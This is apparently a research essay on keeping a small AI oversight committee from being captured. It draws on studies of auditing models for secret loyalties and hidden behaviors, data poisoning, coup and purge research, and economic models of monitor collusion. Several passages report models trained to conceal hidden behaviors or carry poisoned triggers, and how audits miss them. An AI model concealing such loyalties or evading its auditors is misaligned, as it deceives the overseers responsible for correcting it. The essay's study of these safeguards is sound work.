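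A small committee has one advantage, because its auditors have a short list of suspects. They could repeat the audit with each of the seven names, although this would miss a loyalty to an outsider. They would also need to compare the results with those from an untampered model to avoid falsely accusing an overseer of tampering. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the name and the trigger, some models with no planted loyalty produced answers that looked loyal, and the smallest model did so in 70 percent of audits.

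Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of the data for signs of trouble, and it picked out incriminating examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though with more false alarms. However, these examples openly encouraged violence, and other researchers have shown that models can pick up hidden traits from data that looks harmless. Lamerton and Roger also cite a finding that about 250 corrupted documents can be enough to plant a simple trigger in a fairly small model. If those 250 were hidden among 10 million documents, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false alarms, making the corrupted documents hard to find.

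Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviors and was trained to conceal it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time through ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best additional tool, which prompted the model to continue many different pieces of text.

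Success varied widely depending on how the models were trained. It averaged only about 22 percent across the tools on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A plotter would presumably choose the method that is hardest to detect. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

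One tool also altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but this often made models admit to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. If an AI admitted that it secretly served an overseer, the admission would therefore need support from other evidence, such as the training data or a record of who changed the model.

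### Checks that reveal only violations

Reading all the logs would expose overseers' unfinished ideas, negotiating positions and private worries as well as any plots. Structured transparency means sharing only the information that a particular purpose requires, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) describes how technical tools can make this possible. A program much like the auditing program Kokotajlo described could search the committee's encrypted logs for breaches of specific rules, such as training a model without the required approvals, and report only those breaches.

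*Syft 0.5* (2021) lists the main parts of such a system. Input privacy would let the program check the logs without showing them to the monitor. Output privacy would keep the monitor from inferring the rest of the logs from the program's reports. Input verification would show that the logs were genuine, and output verification would show that the program had applied the agreed rules correctly. Flow governance would determine who could change the rules or see more of the logs, perhaps by requiring several parties to agree.

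These protections reduce what the monitor learns, but they don't make the program's judgments more accurate. If it checked each member once a month and wrongly reported a breach in 1 percent of checks, a loyal committee would have about a 57 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Someone would then have to read the relevant entries, so the system needs a way to reveal a few lines without opening the whole log. A monitor who can ask unlimited questions could also infer private information from a long series of yes-or-no answers.

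A digital signature can prove that nobody altered a log, but not that the log is complete. The committee's computers would need a separate check, such as comparing the total computing power they used with the amount the logs account for. A large difference would suggest unrecorded work without revealing what anyone had asked the AI to do.

The program can also detect only violations of the rules. It could easily detect a member who trains a model without approval. But if four members first voted to abolish the approval requirement, the program would not report the same training, because it would no longer be a violation.

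## Does watching and expelling members prevent plots or provoke them?

If the seven-member committee expels a member for plotting, based on a monitor's evidence, the other six learn that their colleagues can vote them out too. Each must then decide whether to trust the process or act first. Rulers of dictatorships and their closest allies face a similar choice, usually without a court to protect the loser. Economists and political scientists have studied that choice using formal models and data on coups.

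### Regular meetings and mistaken rebellions

A dictator needs generals, ministers and other allies, and keeps them loyal by promising them a share of power. He may later break the promise by slowly moving his own people into key posts. His allies can punish him by rebelling, but they see little of what he does. A general whose budget shrinks can't easily tell whether the ruler is weakening him or the country has had a bad harvest.

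In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Boix and Svolik (2013) argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help with this problem. Allies who meet regularly and see the same information can catch a power grab earlier, and they are less likely to rebel against a leader who has kept the bargain.

Suppose a leader attempts a power grab in one year out of twenty. Warning signs appear in 90 percent of those years, but also in 10 percent of ordinary years. Allies who rebel at every warning will rebel in about 14 percent of years, and about two-thirds of their rebellions will be mistakes. If regular meetings cut false warnings to 1 percent of ordinary years, allies will rebel in about 5 percent of years and be wrong about one time in six. An honest leader also gains, which helps explain why a dictator might accept a council that limits him.

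The shared logs of the fictional committee in *AI 2027* could work the same way. If one member suddenly uses far more computing power, the others can look up the reason before they start planning against that member.

However, information restrains a leader only if the allies can act on it. Boix and Svolik expect the institutions to fail without a credible threat of rebellion. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, similarly finds that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over resources. Overseers who can read the logs but can't suspend anyone's access to the AI would resemble a powerless advisory council.

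Meetings also help some discontented allies more than others. Allies who think the leader is incompetent may be able to replace him through a party committee. Plotters who want to abolish the regime can't do that through a committee, and may attend every meeting while they prepare.

### Why seven may last and six may not

The economist Gordon Tullock expected juntas to shrink as members plotted against one another and the losers left, until one man remained. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, a 2008 paper by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, models how such groups form and explains why the shrinking might stop before the group is down to one man. They quote Tullock's prediction in another paper that builds on this model.

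In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, which might be votes, soldiers or money. Under majority rule, any group with more than half of the power can expel everyone else. Those who stay divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so each member would prefer a smaller group. Expelled members get nothing and can't come back. Nobody can make a binding promise to spare an ally later.

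A coalition lasts if no smaller group within it is strong enough to expel the rest and would itself last. This test starts with a single person and works up to larger groups. Suppose the members have nearly equal power, with small differences that prevent exact ties.

A group of one is stable because there is nobody to expel. A group of two is not, because the slightly stronger member can expel the other. A group of three is stable because, although any two members could expel the third, the weaker of those two would be expelled next and so refuses to join in.

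Groups of four and five don't last, because three members can expel the others and then stay together safely. Groups of six don't last either, because the strongest three have slightly more than half the power and can expel the weakest three.

In a body of seven, a majority takes at least four members. But a group of four, five or six would later shrink to three, so the members who would lose their places later have no reason to join the plot. That leaves only three supporters, one short of a majority, so all seven stay. The next size that lasts is 15.

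If the committee expels one of its seven members for a real conspiracy, six remain, and three of them can expel the other three. The members who expect to lose that second contest may therefore vote to keep the plotter. The three strongest members need at least one of those votes to reach the four required for the first expulsion, so the committee might be afraid to act even on convincing evidence from surveillance.

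The committee could avoid this by filling the empty seat immediately. If every overseer had a named substitute, chosen in advance by someone outside the committee, an expulsion would still leave seven members of roughly equal power. A plotter would also gain less by arranging a colleague's removal.

Raising the threshold for expulsion sometimes helps. If expelling members took more than 60 percent of the power, a committee of six would shrink only to four, and with a threshold of 75 percent it would shrink only to five. But a committee of three, which lasts under majority rule, would not last with a 60 percent threshold. Two members could expel the third and then feel safe, because neither would have enough power to expel the other.

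The result for seven is also fragile, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that no two groups have exactly equal power. On the seven-member committee, each person has one vote and a tied motion fails, so the sizes that pass the test are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Two members last because neither can outvote the other, while three can shrink to two. Four last because if three expelled the fourth, two of them could then expel the remaining one. Any four of the seven could therefore expel the other three without risking expulsion themselves. Anyone using this model to choose a committee's size should first settle what happens in a tie.

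Large differences in power matter more than ties. Suppose four people have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker members have 12 of the 22 units, so they can expel the strongest, and none of them can then dominate the other two. None of them can safely side with the strongest member, who would have more than half the power in any smaller group and could expel the others. But if the strongest had 13 units, this person would have more than half the total and could expel everyone else. A member whose AI is pulling ahead is therefore in danger until the lead becomes decisive, and has a reason to hide the lead until then.

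The model leaves out much that would protect real overseers, such as courts, friendships and the harm a purge can do to those who carry it out. It also assumes that everyone knows how powerful everyone else is, which would be false if one member had an AI with a secret loyalty. The model therefore can't show that an expulsion from an AI oversight body would cause a purge. It does show why loyal members might fear one, and that fear would be reasonable wherever a majority could expel anyone without explaining why to an outsider.

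### Rulers purge when it is safe

In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) argues that dictators purge their allies when a coup is unlikely, because a visible purge may provoke the coup they fear.

In Sudduth's model, the dictator first decides how hard to purge. The elite, meaning the officers and officials who could overthrow him, then decide whether to attempt a coup immediately or wait. The purge weakens them only after a delay, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. The elite compare their chance of success now, *p*₁, with their chance later, which a purge of strength *c* reduces from *p*₂ to *p*₂/(1 + *c*).

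Suppose a coup has a 10 percent chance of success today and would have a 30 percent chance next year. The elite would tolerate a purge that cut next year's chance to 15 percent, because they would still be better off waiting, and the most they would tolerate is a cut to 10 percent. If the numbers were reversed, with 30 percent today and 10 percent next year, they would strike immediately, even without a purge, because they would expect the dictator to exploit their weakness later.

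Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify political purges of people with access to armed force. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Those who had seized power in a coup faced an unusually low risk of another coup for roughly their first three years, probably because the coup had just shown how much support they had. They were also more likely than other leaders to purge during roughly their first six years, and some of the people they purged had helped them take power.

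The same pattern appears when a country's estimated coup risk departs from its usual level. Sudduth finds that a rise of one percentage point is associated with roughly 9 percent lower odds of a purge reaching a higher level of the military. Leaders who had purged more often in the past were also more likely to purge again, which is evidence against the idea that early purges remove the need for later ones.

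Several leaders moved against their officers at the wrong time. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had taken over the main state buildings and arrested Sharif and the new chief. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. Gaafar Nimeiry of Sudan dismissed three officers who had helped bring him to power, and one of them launched a coup, but Nimeiry was luckier because most of the army refused to join.

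These results don't show that purges prevent coups. Rulers choose moments when they expect to get away with a purge, so actual purges are probably safer than purges at random times would be. Even so, the ruler loses supporters with each one, and purges in autocracies tend to coincide with a higher risk of coups.

Sudduth's findings would help an AI oversight body judge an accusation by its timing. A monitor looking for real plots will report one whenever the evidence appears, but a member who wants to take over will prefer to accuse colleagues when they are weak, perhaps just after they have lost staff or access to the newest model. Someone who makes an accusation at such a moment deserves more suspicion.

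Goldring and Matthews (2021) found in *To Purge or Not to Purge?* that dictators are most likely to purge first-generation elites, who have strong links to other elites and could negotiate their own positions. On an AI committee, the equivalent might be founding members with independent reputations and good contacts at the AI companies. They would be among the people best able to resist a takeover, so a wave of expulsions that began with them would be a bad sign.

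### Adding a rival force

Rulers also try to protect themselves by counterbalancing, which means creating presidential guards, secret police or militias outside the regular army's command. Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing, which covers any measure that makes it harder for insiders to overthrow a ruler. An oversight body would do something similar if it gave its monitor a security force, or an AI system that could overrule the one the members use.

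*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined data from many countries with 16 case studies and found that counterbalancing the army with rival forces makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but is not associated with fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin later explained in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that rival forces can breed resentment in the army.

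These two effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed, which is close to the historical average. The annual risk of losing power is then 2 percent. If a new guard raised the chance of an attempt to 6 percent and cut the success rate to 30 percent, the risk would fall only to 1.8 percent. The guard would become much more useful if the army's resentment later faded and the success rate stayed low. All these figures are invented except the initial 50 percent success rate.

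The kind of security force seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Of these forces, an intelligence service is the most like a monitor that watches overseers, so the finding is discouraging. But De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

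The political scientist Jonathan Powell concluded in a doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing does prevent coups, though it can also make insurgencies easier to organize. He studied coup-proofing more broadly than De Bruin did, so his result doesn't directly contradict hers. Like De Bruin's work, a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, casts doubt on whether counterbalancing prevents coups. It also raises the question of how far the results for coup success depend on the way researchers measure it.

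De Bruin's case studies suggest that rival forces stop coups mainly by resisting them, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard expect a new ruler to demote them or disband the guard, so they fight for the current one. The people who run an AI committee's emergency shutdown should likewise have something to lose if one member takes over. If they expect to keep their jobs whoever wins, they may wait for the outcome instead of resisting.

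De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. According to The Strategy Bridge, the book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to a civil war. Two AI systems under rival commands could create a similar danger if each had authority to disable the other.

### Venice's Council of Ten

Venice set up its Council of Ten in 1310, after a failed armed revolt by a group of nobles. The council's job was to find and punish conspiracies against the republic, including those of the ruling class. The Great Council, the much larger assembly of nobles, elected the Ten for one-year terms and barred them from serving two terms in a row. No family could have two members on the Ten at the same time. The Ten met with the doge, Venice's head of state, and his six councillors, and chose new heads from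 among themselves every month.

The best-known case handled by Venice's Council of Ten came in 1355. Doge Marin Falier, elected the year before, joined a plot to kill leading nobles and make himself prince. Some of the people drawn into the plot warned noblemen they wanted to protect, and the warnings reached the authorities. The Ten invited twenty more nobles to join them in judging the case, convicted Falier and had him beheaded that April. The nobles elected another doge within days.

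Informers exposed this plot, as is likely when a plot needs many recruits. The council contributed by acting against the highest officer of the state on their warning, without starting a wider struggle for power. Its members did not depend on Falier for their seats, and they could not keep his office for themselves because other nobles chose his successor. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, those who expel a member divide that member's share.

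The Ten tried people in secret and gradually extended their authority into foreign policy and finance. In 1622 they executed a senator, Antonio Foscarini, on false testimony, and cleared his name the following year. But the Great Council could limit them. In 1582 it refused to elect the additional members who had helped the Ten extend their reach, and the Ten lost some of their powers. The republic survived until Napoleon's invasion in 1797. Its wealth, its position in a lagoon and many other things also helped it last, so its survival is only modest evidence for the design of the Ten.

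### Robespierre's unnamed enemies

Members of the Committee of Public Safety in revolutionary France had much less protection. By the summer of 1794 the committee dominated the government, but the National Convention, the elected assembly, could still vote to replace them. In June, allies of Maximilien Robespierre, the committee's most famous member, had pushed through a law that denied defense lawyers to people on trial for political crimes. Many deputies feared that it also weakened their own protection from arrest.

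On July 26 Robespierre told the Convention that some of its deputies and members of the governing committees were conspiring. When deputies demanded names, he refused. That night several men who thought he meant them organized against him, and some of his fellow committee members turned on him. The next day the Convention shouted him down and ordered his arrest. Supporters in the city government freed him for a few hours, but the Convention's forces recaptured him, and he was guillotined on July 28 with 21 others.

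Keeping the names secret turned a threat to a few people into a threat to almost everyone. Suppose someone on the seven-member committee announces that three of the other six are traitors. If the accuser names them, those three have an urgent reason to fight back, but they can't win a vote alone. If the accuser doesn't name them, all six may think they have an even chance of being on the list, and together they can easily expel the accuser.

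The deputies' fear fits Sudduth's model. They had the votes that day and expected to be weaker later, so they had little reason to wait. If an accusation becomes public before the committee has suspended the suspects' access, the suspects have the same fear and the same opportunity.

### Purges run from the top

Stalin avoided Robespierre's mistake. The Soviet Communist Party's 1934 congress elected a Central Committee of 139 full and candidate members. Nikita Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that the authorities had arrested and shot 98 of them, or about 70 percent, mostly in 1937 and 1938. During those years the committee approved the expulsion of many of its own members.

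Stalin's victims had little chance to act together. The Central Committee met only a few times a year, and Stalin controlled the secret police, the NKVD. He also removed people in groups, so those who remained could hope to be spared. Interrogators used torture to obtain confessions that named more suspects. If each prisoner named two new people, one arrest would grow to 127 after six rounds, even if nobody had conspired.

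The purge secured Stalin's position by destroying the Central Committee's ability to restrain him, and he ruled until his death in 1953. Surveillance and expulsion can thus prevent plots against a leader while completing that leader's capture of the body, which a count of prevented coups would not measure.

A more recent case is China's seven-member Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In October 2022, the Communist Party named Xi Jinping chairman for a third term and named six other members. The government removed Li Shangfu from the commission in October 2023. It suspended Miao Hua in November 2024 and removed him the following June. The party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen, in October 2025. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, who headed the joint staff.

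By the end of that month, only Xi, the chairman, and Zhang Shengmin remained of the original seven. Zhang was in charge of watching the others as head of the commission's discipline inspection body, which investigates corruption and disloyalty in the military.

Official statements mostly described corruption and breaches of discipline. The army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the chairman's authority over the commission. The purge has not provoked a known coup, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the five was plotting. The purge may have been a response to real bribery, which has long been common in the Chinese military.

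Near-equality never protected this commission, because its rules give the chairman the final say. The other six members could not safely combine against him as the model's weaker members can. Xi also left the seats of removed members empty, so each removal left fewer people who could object to the next. The commission lost experience too, since Zhang Youxia and Liu were among the few senior Chinese officers who had fought in a war. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes how dictators often give loyalists jobs that require competence because this improves the dictators' chances of survival. An AI oversight body that favored loyalists in the same way might lose the members best able to recognize a dangerous model.

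### Making it safe to stay

The people who removed Falier could not take his place, and they had no obvious reason to go on to remove other nobles. Stalin could use each expulsion to prepare the next. Robespierre seemed ready to do the same, and his colleagues stopped him while they still had the votes. The most important factors in each case were whether the remaining members could expect to be safe and who gained from the empty seat. The severity of the punishment doesn't explain the difference, since Venice beheaded Falier, its doge.

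However, the severity of the punishment affects what frightened members will do. Suppose an overseer values keeping their position at 1 and a failed first strike at 0. If a strike has a 40 percent chance of success and expulsion means death, also valued at 0, the overseer should strike once the chance of expulsion exceeds 60 percent. If an expelled overseer could instead go home to a life worth 0.5, waiting would be better even if expulsion were certain.

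Mild treatment makes a loyal but frightened member less likely to turn to conspiracy, but it also weakens deterrence because an ambitious plotter risks less. An oversight body could partly avoid this trade-off by reserving severe penalties for people who resist removal or use the AI against their colleagues. Members who gave up their access during an inquiry would keep their freedom and income. These penalties would do little to deter a plotter who expected never to be caught, so the body would still depend on finding the plot early.

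The accused also need reason to believe that an inquiry can clear them. A fixed deadline, judges from outside the committee and access to the evidence would help. So would limiting each inquiry to named people and specific acts, because the other members could then see that they were not its targets. A monitor that announced an inquiry into "disloyalty" among unnamed members would repeat Robespierre's error.

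Routine logging of everyone raises fewer of these fears than a search prompted by suspicion. But the same logs would become threatening if only the chair could read them, or if members saw them only when the chair wanted someone removed.

### From generals to overseers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from states where the losers could expect prison or death and no independent court could stop a purge. An overseer expelled from an American or European AI body could usually sue, speak to the press and find another job. The evidence from autocracies therefore probably overstates how readily overseers would fight back. It would be more relevant in an emergency, or if the committee gained enough power to ignore the courts.

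A committee could also cancel an overseer's access to the AI in seconds, leaving far less time for a counterattack than Musharraf's supporters had after Sharif dismissed him. They could still fight for him because the announcement did not change whom they obeyed. Fast removal would help an honest committee, but it would help a corrupt chair even more, because the chair could lock out six colleagues before any of them understood what was happening. Requiring several people to approve a suspension would slow the chair down, but it would also give a real plotter more warning.

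Canceling access might also come too late if the member had already set AI agents to work elsewhere. These agents could act for the member without further instructions, as Musharraf's soldiers did for him. The committee would have to find and stop any agents a suspect had left running before telling the suspect about an inquiry.

Progress in AI could also shift power among overseers much faster than politics usually shifts it among generals. A company executive who expects to control a far stronger model in six months resembles Sudduth's elite whose chances are about to improve, and has good reason to cooperate, accept modest restrictions and wait. A quiet committee could therefore be stable, or its most dangerous member could simply have no reason to act yet. Colleagues who understood this might want to move against the executive before the new model was ready, even if the executive had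 done nothing wrong. Giving all the overseers access to the new model at the same time would give both sides much less reason to plot.

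## Who watches the monitor

A monitor can take a bribe, give in to a threat or stop paying attention. The seven-member committee could appoint a second monitor to check the first, but the second could fail in the same ways, and so could a third. If every monitor needs another, the committee can never stop appointing them.

The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem in a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives but can't trust the guards. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal with a character in Plato's *Republic* who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought modern officials clearly need guarding, but observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available."

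According to Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when everyone, including the guards, does better by keeping the rules than by breaking them. A charter may require the monitor to report honestly, but the monitor can still sell its silence or make a false accusation. The committee has to make those options less attractive than honest reporting.

### Guards in a line and guards in a circle

Hurwicz saw several ways to end the regress. Some rules need no human guard. For example, spikes that slash tires can enforce the rule against leaving a parking lot by the wrong exit. A lock that opens only with several members' keys could similarly constrain the committee, although somebody has to install and maintain it. Some people are also honest, and Hurwicz called them "intervenors" if they have both the will and the power to correct corrupt guards below them.

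Even selfish people may enforce the rules. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials then ran a sting operation that led to arrests and advanced the officials' careers. Voters can also act as the final guards by voting out supervisors who tolerate corruption. But voters are a weak safeguard for an AI oversight body, because they can't read secret logs and might not get another election after a successful takeover.

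Hurwicz also imagined a circle in which guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. This works if watching someone is enough to keep them honest. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle looks vulnerable to collusion, where all three guards could share the treasure, partly because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches them.

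Strulovici's own model has a line of monitors who care only about money. Each can investigate the previous one, make an accusation without investigating, or offer to hide a discovery for a payment. Suppose the second monitor finds that the first has made a false accusation, which carries a fine of 100. If the reward for exposing this is only 60, both are better off if the first pays the second 80 to keep quiet. The reward must be at least 100 to prevent the deal.

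But a reward of 100 tempts the second monitor to accuse the first without investigating. If a third monitor always investigates honestly and detects 80 percent of baseless accusations, the fine for making one must be at least 125. The third monitor's reward for exposing the second must also be at least 125, or the two will make a deal. At this rate, the rewards grow by a quarter with each new monitor and reach about nine times the first reward after ten more monitors.

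No budget can cover rewards that grow forever. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor investigates honestly, because each expects the later ones to fail. The proof requires that investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and that every monitor can bargain with the person it is watching. A committee can therefore avoid this result either by finding some monitors with a conscience or by making the bargains harder to strike.

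### Side deals between watcher and watched

Collusion is a side deal in which a monitor and the person being monitored agree to hide something from everyone else. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) began the economic study of such deals with a model of three people: a principal who wants to know what is happening, a supervisor who can find out, and an agent who does the work.

In Tirole's example, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports the number of faulty ones to the employer. If the employer could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary would be enough to get honest reports, since the engineer would gain nothing by lying. But when favors can be hidden, a worker who loses pay for each faulty piece will offer the engineer something for a favorable report, and the fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to refuse. In the extreme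 case, the reports become worthless, and the employer would do better not to hire an engineer.

The favors are seldom money, which would be easy to recognize as a bribe. Workers may do their foreman a favor by keeping the shop free of complaints and strikes. Defense contractors hire officials who once dealt with them, and can always say they hired them for their talent. An AI company executive on the committee could offer jobs to the monitor's staff and give the same excuse.

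Tirole also explains why a supervisor is more likely to side with the agent than with the principal. The worker knows roughly how many pieces were faulty and so can tell whether the engineer has kept a promise to hide them, but the employer can't tell whether the engineer has been loyal. On the committee, the executive who sent a suspicious request would know whether the monitor had reported it, while the other six members would not know there was anything to report.

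A monitor can also accept payment in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include such deals between the agent and the supervisor. This may be harder to expose than a false report, because the monitor can later say truthfully that it found nothing.

One of Tirole's remedies is to give supervisors less discretion. If the committee's rules required every unapproved training run to be reported directly to two outside bodies, the monitor could not take a bribe to keep quiet about one. But the outside bodies would also receive many reports that a sensible monitor would have dismissed.

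### Paying a monitor to pay attention

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) is about laziness, which is in some ways a harder problem than bribery because it needs no accomplice. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills, but she is too busy to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. A fixed wage removes his reason to lie but doesn't give him a reason to count the cash.

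Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights, she pays him only if he reports a mismatch. On the other nights, she pays him only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his pay.

The committee could use the same method by planting suspicious requests in the AI logs. Suppose it does this on 5 percent of days, chosen at random, and reading the logs takes the monitor 1 unit of effort a day. A monitor who always reports "clean" without reading them still earns the reward for a correct clean report on 95 percent of days. Reading adds only the reward for catching a planted request on the other 5 percent. It is worth the effort only if 5 percent of that reward is more than 1 unit, so the reward must exceed 20 units.

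The reward for a correct clean report must also exceed about 1.05, or the monitor would do just as well by reporting a violation every day. With rewards of 2 for a correct clean report and 30 for a correct violation report, a diligent monitor earns an average of 2.4 a day after the cost of effort, compared with 1.9 for one who always reports "clean" and 1.5 for one who always reports a violation.

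The reward must be larger when tests are rarer. If the organizer plants a violation on only 1 percent of days, the reward must exceed 100, and Rahman acknowledges that real employers may be unable to pay such sums. The reward must also be larger when violations are harder to detect. A monitor who finds only half of the planted violations, even when attentive, would need more than 40 for each catch at the 5 percent rate. This is a serious drawback because subtle plots are what the committee most wants its monitor to find.

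The monitor can't tell a real violation from a planted one. If planted violations are much more common, the monitor will report whatever it finds in the hope of a reward, and the organizer will know that the report is genuine because nothing was planted that day. The committee should pay for these verified discoveries too, since under Ann's original deal Bob would lose a night's pay for catching an actual thief.

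Versions of this scheme are common. American airport security projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens. The Government Accountability Office has smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test border patrols. Police investigators in Oakland and New York dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who would turn them in. They also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for a fee, which tested honesty as well as attention. An AI oversight body could likewise test its monitor with fake bribes. A real bribe would then be riskier, because the monitor could not be sure it wasn't a test.

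### Who can plant a violation

Rahman's scheme fails if the monitor knows when a test is coming, so the monitor can't organize the tests. The overseers can't either, because an overseer planning a real violation could tell the monitor that nothing was planted that day and offer to pay for silence. Rahman concedes that the scheme is open to this kind of collusion, and Strulovici makes the related criticism that the organizer may be corrupt too.

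For the seven-member committee, the best organizer would probably be an outside body that gains nothing from the committee's decisions, such as a legislature's audit office. Its staff would need to keep a secret, but they would not need access to any overseer's messages or bank records. The chain of monitors would then end with people who have a much smaller job than the monitor and hold much less sensitive information.

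Even the small job of organizing these tests needs safeguards. In the earlier example, the executive who asked the AI to corrupt the next model's training data claimed to be testing the auditors. Depositing a sealed list of planted violations with a court before the tests begin would expose that lie. But it would not stop a corrupt organizer from planting a violation in a loyal member's name and leaving it off the list. Tests should therefore use dedicated accounts, with the record linking accounts to real people also sealed, so that a planted request cannot be traced to an actual overseer.

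The tests also cover only what an organizer can fake. A planted log entry tests whether the monitor reads logs, but not whether the monitor would notice two members meeting privately.

### Making silence harder to buy

Planted violations mostly solve the problem of inattention. Other methods make it harder for a monitor and an overseer to agree on a deal or to trust each other afterward.

The committee could let rival groups choose the monitors. A monitor appointed by the executive's opponents has a reason to refuse the executive's favors, much as Hurwicz's ambitious officials had a reason to run their sting. The rivalry also gives the monitor a motive to invent charges, so the committee would need to see the monitor's evidence, not just its conclusions.

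Many side deals depend on both sides expecting to keep dealing with each other, and rotating monitors removes that expectation. Suppose an overseer does the monitor a favor worth 5 every month, and the monitor could gain 20 by exposing the arrangement. A monitor with a year left in the job will keep quiet, because the remaining favors are worth 60. With two months left, they are worth only 10, so the monitor gains more by exposing the arrangement. Tirole pointed to consultants and France's mobile corps of civil servants as outsiders who don't stay long enough to build up such obligations. But a monitor who leaves every few months may never learn what normal behavior on the committee looks like.

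Random assignment makes it wasteful to corrupt monitors in advance. If a plotter has corrupted four members of a pool of twenty, and the committee draws three by lot for each inquiry, the chance that all three will be corrupt is about 0.4 percent, but the chance that at least one will be, and could warn the plotter, is about 51 percent. The draw also doesn't stop a plotter from waiting until the names are public and then making offers.

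Rewards for exposing collusion give each participant a reason to report the others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the European truck manufacturers who fixed prices for years. One of them, MAN, revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of around €1.2 billion. The others paid €2.93 billion in total, with reductions for those who cooperated.

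Suppose a monitor and an overseer each gain 20 if their deal stays secret. If either confesses, the first to do so loses nothing and the other loses 100. Each does better by staying silent only while the chance that the other will confess is below one in six. If the deal is part of a takeover worth 500 to each of them, that threshold rises to five in six, and immunity would have to come with a very large reward to persuade either to confess.

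A plotter may also threaten a monitor instead of offering favors. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a principal who relies on one informed monitor. If the committee investigates only after the monitor makes a report, the plotter can infer from any investigation that the monitor has talked. Random investigations make that inference unreliable. If the monitor reports something in 10 percent of months, and the committee also investigates in 20 percent of the remaining months, only about 36 percent of investigations will follow a report. A plotter who punished the monitor after every investigation would usually be punishing someone who had reported nothing.

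### Hiding the monitor's price

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that an employer can make monitors harder to bribe by secretly varying their pay. A briber then doesn't know how much to offer.

In a simple example, an official would gain 40 from a crime and lose 100 if a monitor reported it. A monitor who hides the crime has a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing a bonus. If everyone knows the bonus is 80, the monitor expects to lose 40 by lying and will want at least that much as a bribe. The bribe would use up the official's whole gain, so the crime isn't worth committing, but the employer has to promise every monitor 80.

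The employer could instead secretly choose 40 percent of monitors, pay each a bonus of 80, and pay the rest no bonus. An official who offers a tiny bribe will succeed with the 60 percent who get no bonus. The other 40 percent will report the crime, which costs the official 40 on average and again cancels the gain. Every monitor would accept a bribe of 40, but that would also leave the official no profit. The average bonus falls from 80 to 32, a saving of 60 percent, without making the crime profitable. Using more bonus levels, also assigned in secret, would lower the average to about 19.

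New York once did something similar in Operation Ampscam, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could no longer assume that the inspector they were dealing with would accept the usual bribe.

The saving shrinks as the official's gain from the crime grows. If the official stood to gain 90 instead of 40, the scheme with two bonus levels would save only 10 percent, and control of advanced AI would be a very large gain. Random bonuses can even backfire when monitors differ in how much they would mind taking a bribe, because a briber is then already quite uncertain what each would accept. Whether adding uncertainty helps depends on how those differences are distributed, which an employer is unlikely to know. The monitors must also be unable to prove what they earn, or those who are cheapest to bribe could show this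 to a briber.

Ortner and Chassang also warn about judging monitors by their reports, because a fall in reported crime may mean either that officials have become more honest or that they have become better at bribing monitors. A committee whose monitor reports nothing for two years has learned very little, unless the monitor has also been catching planted violations.

### Audited roads and towns

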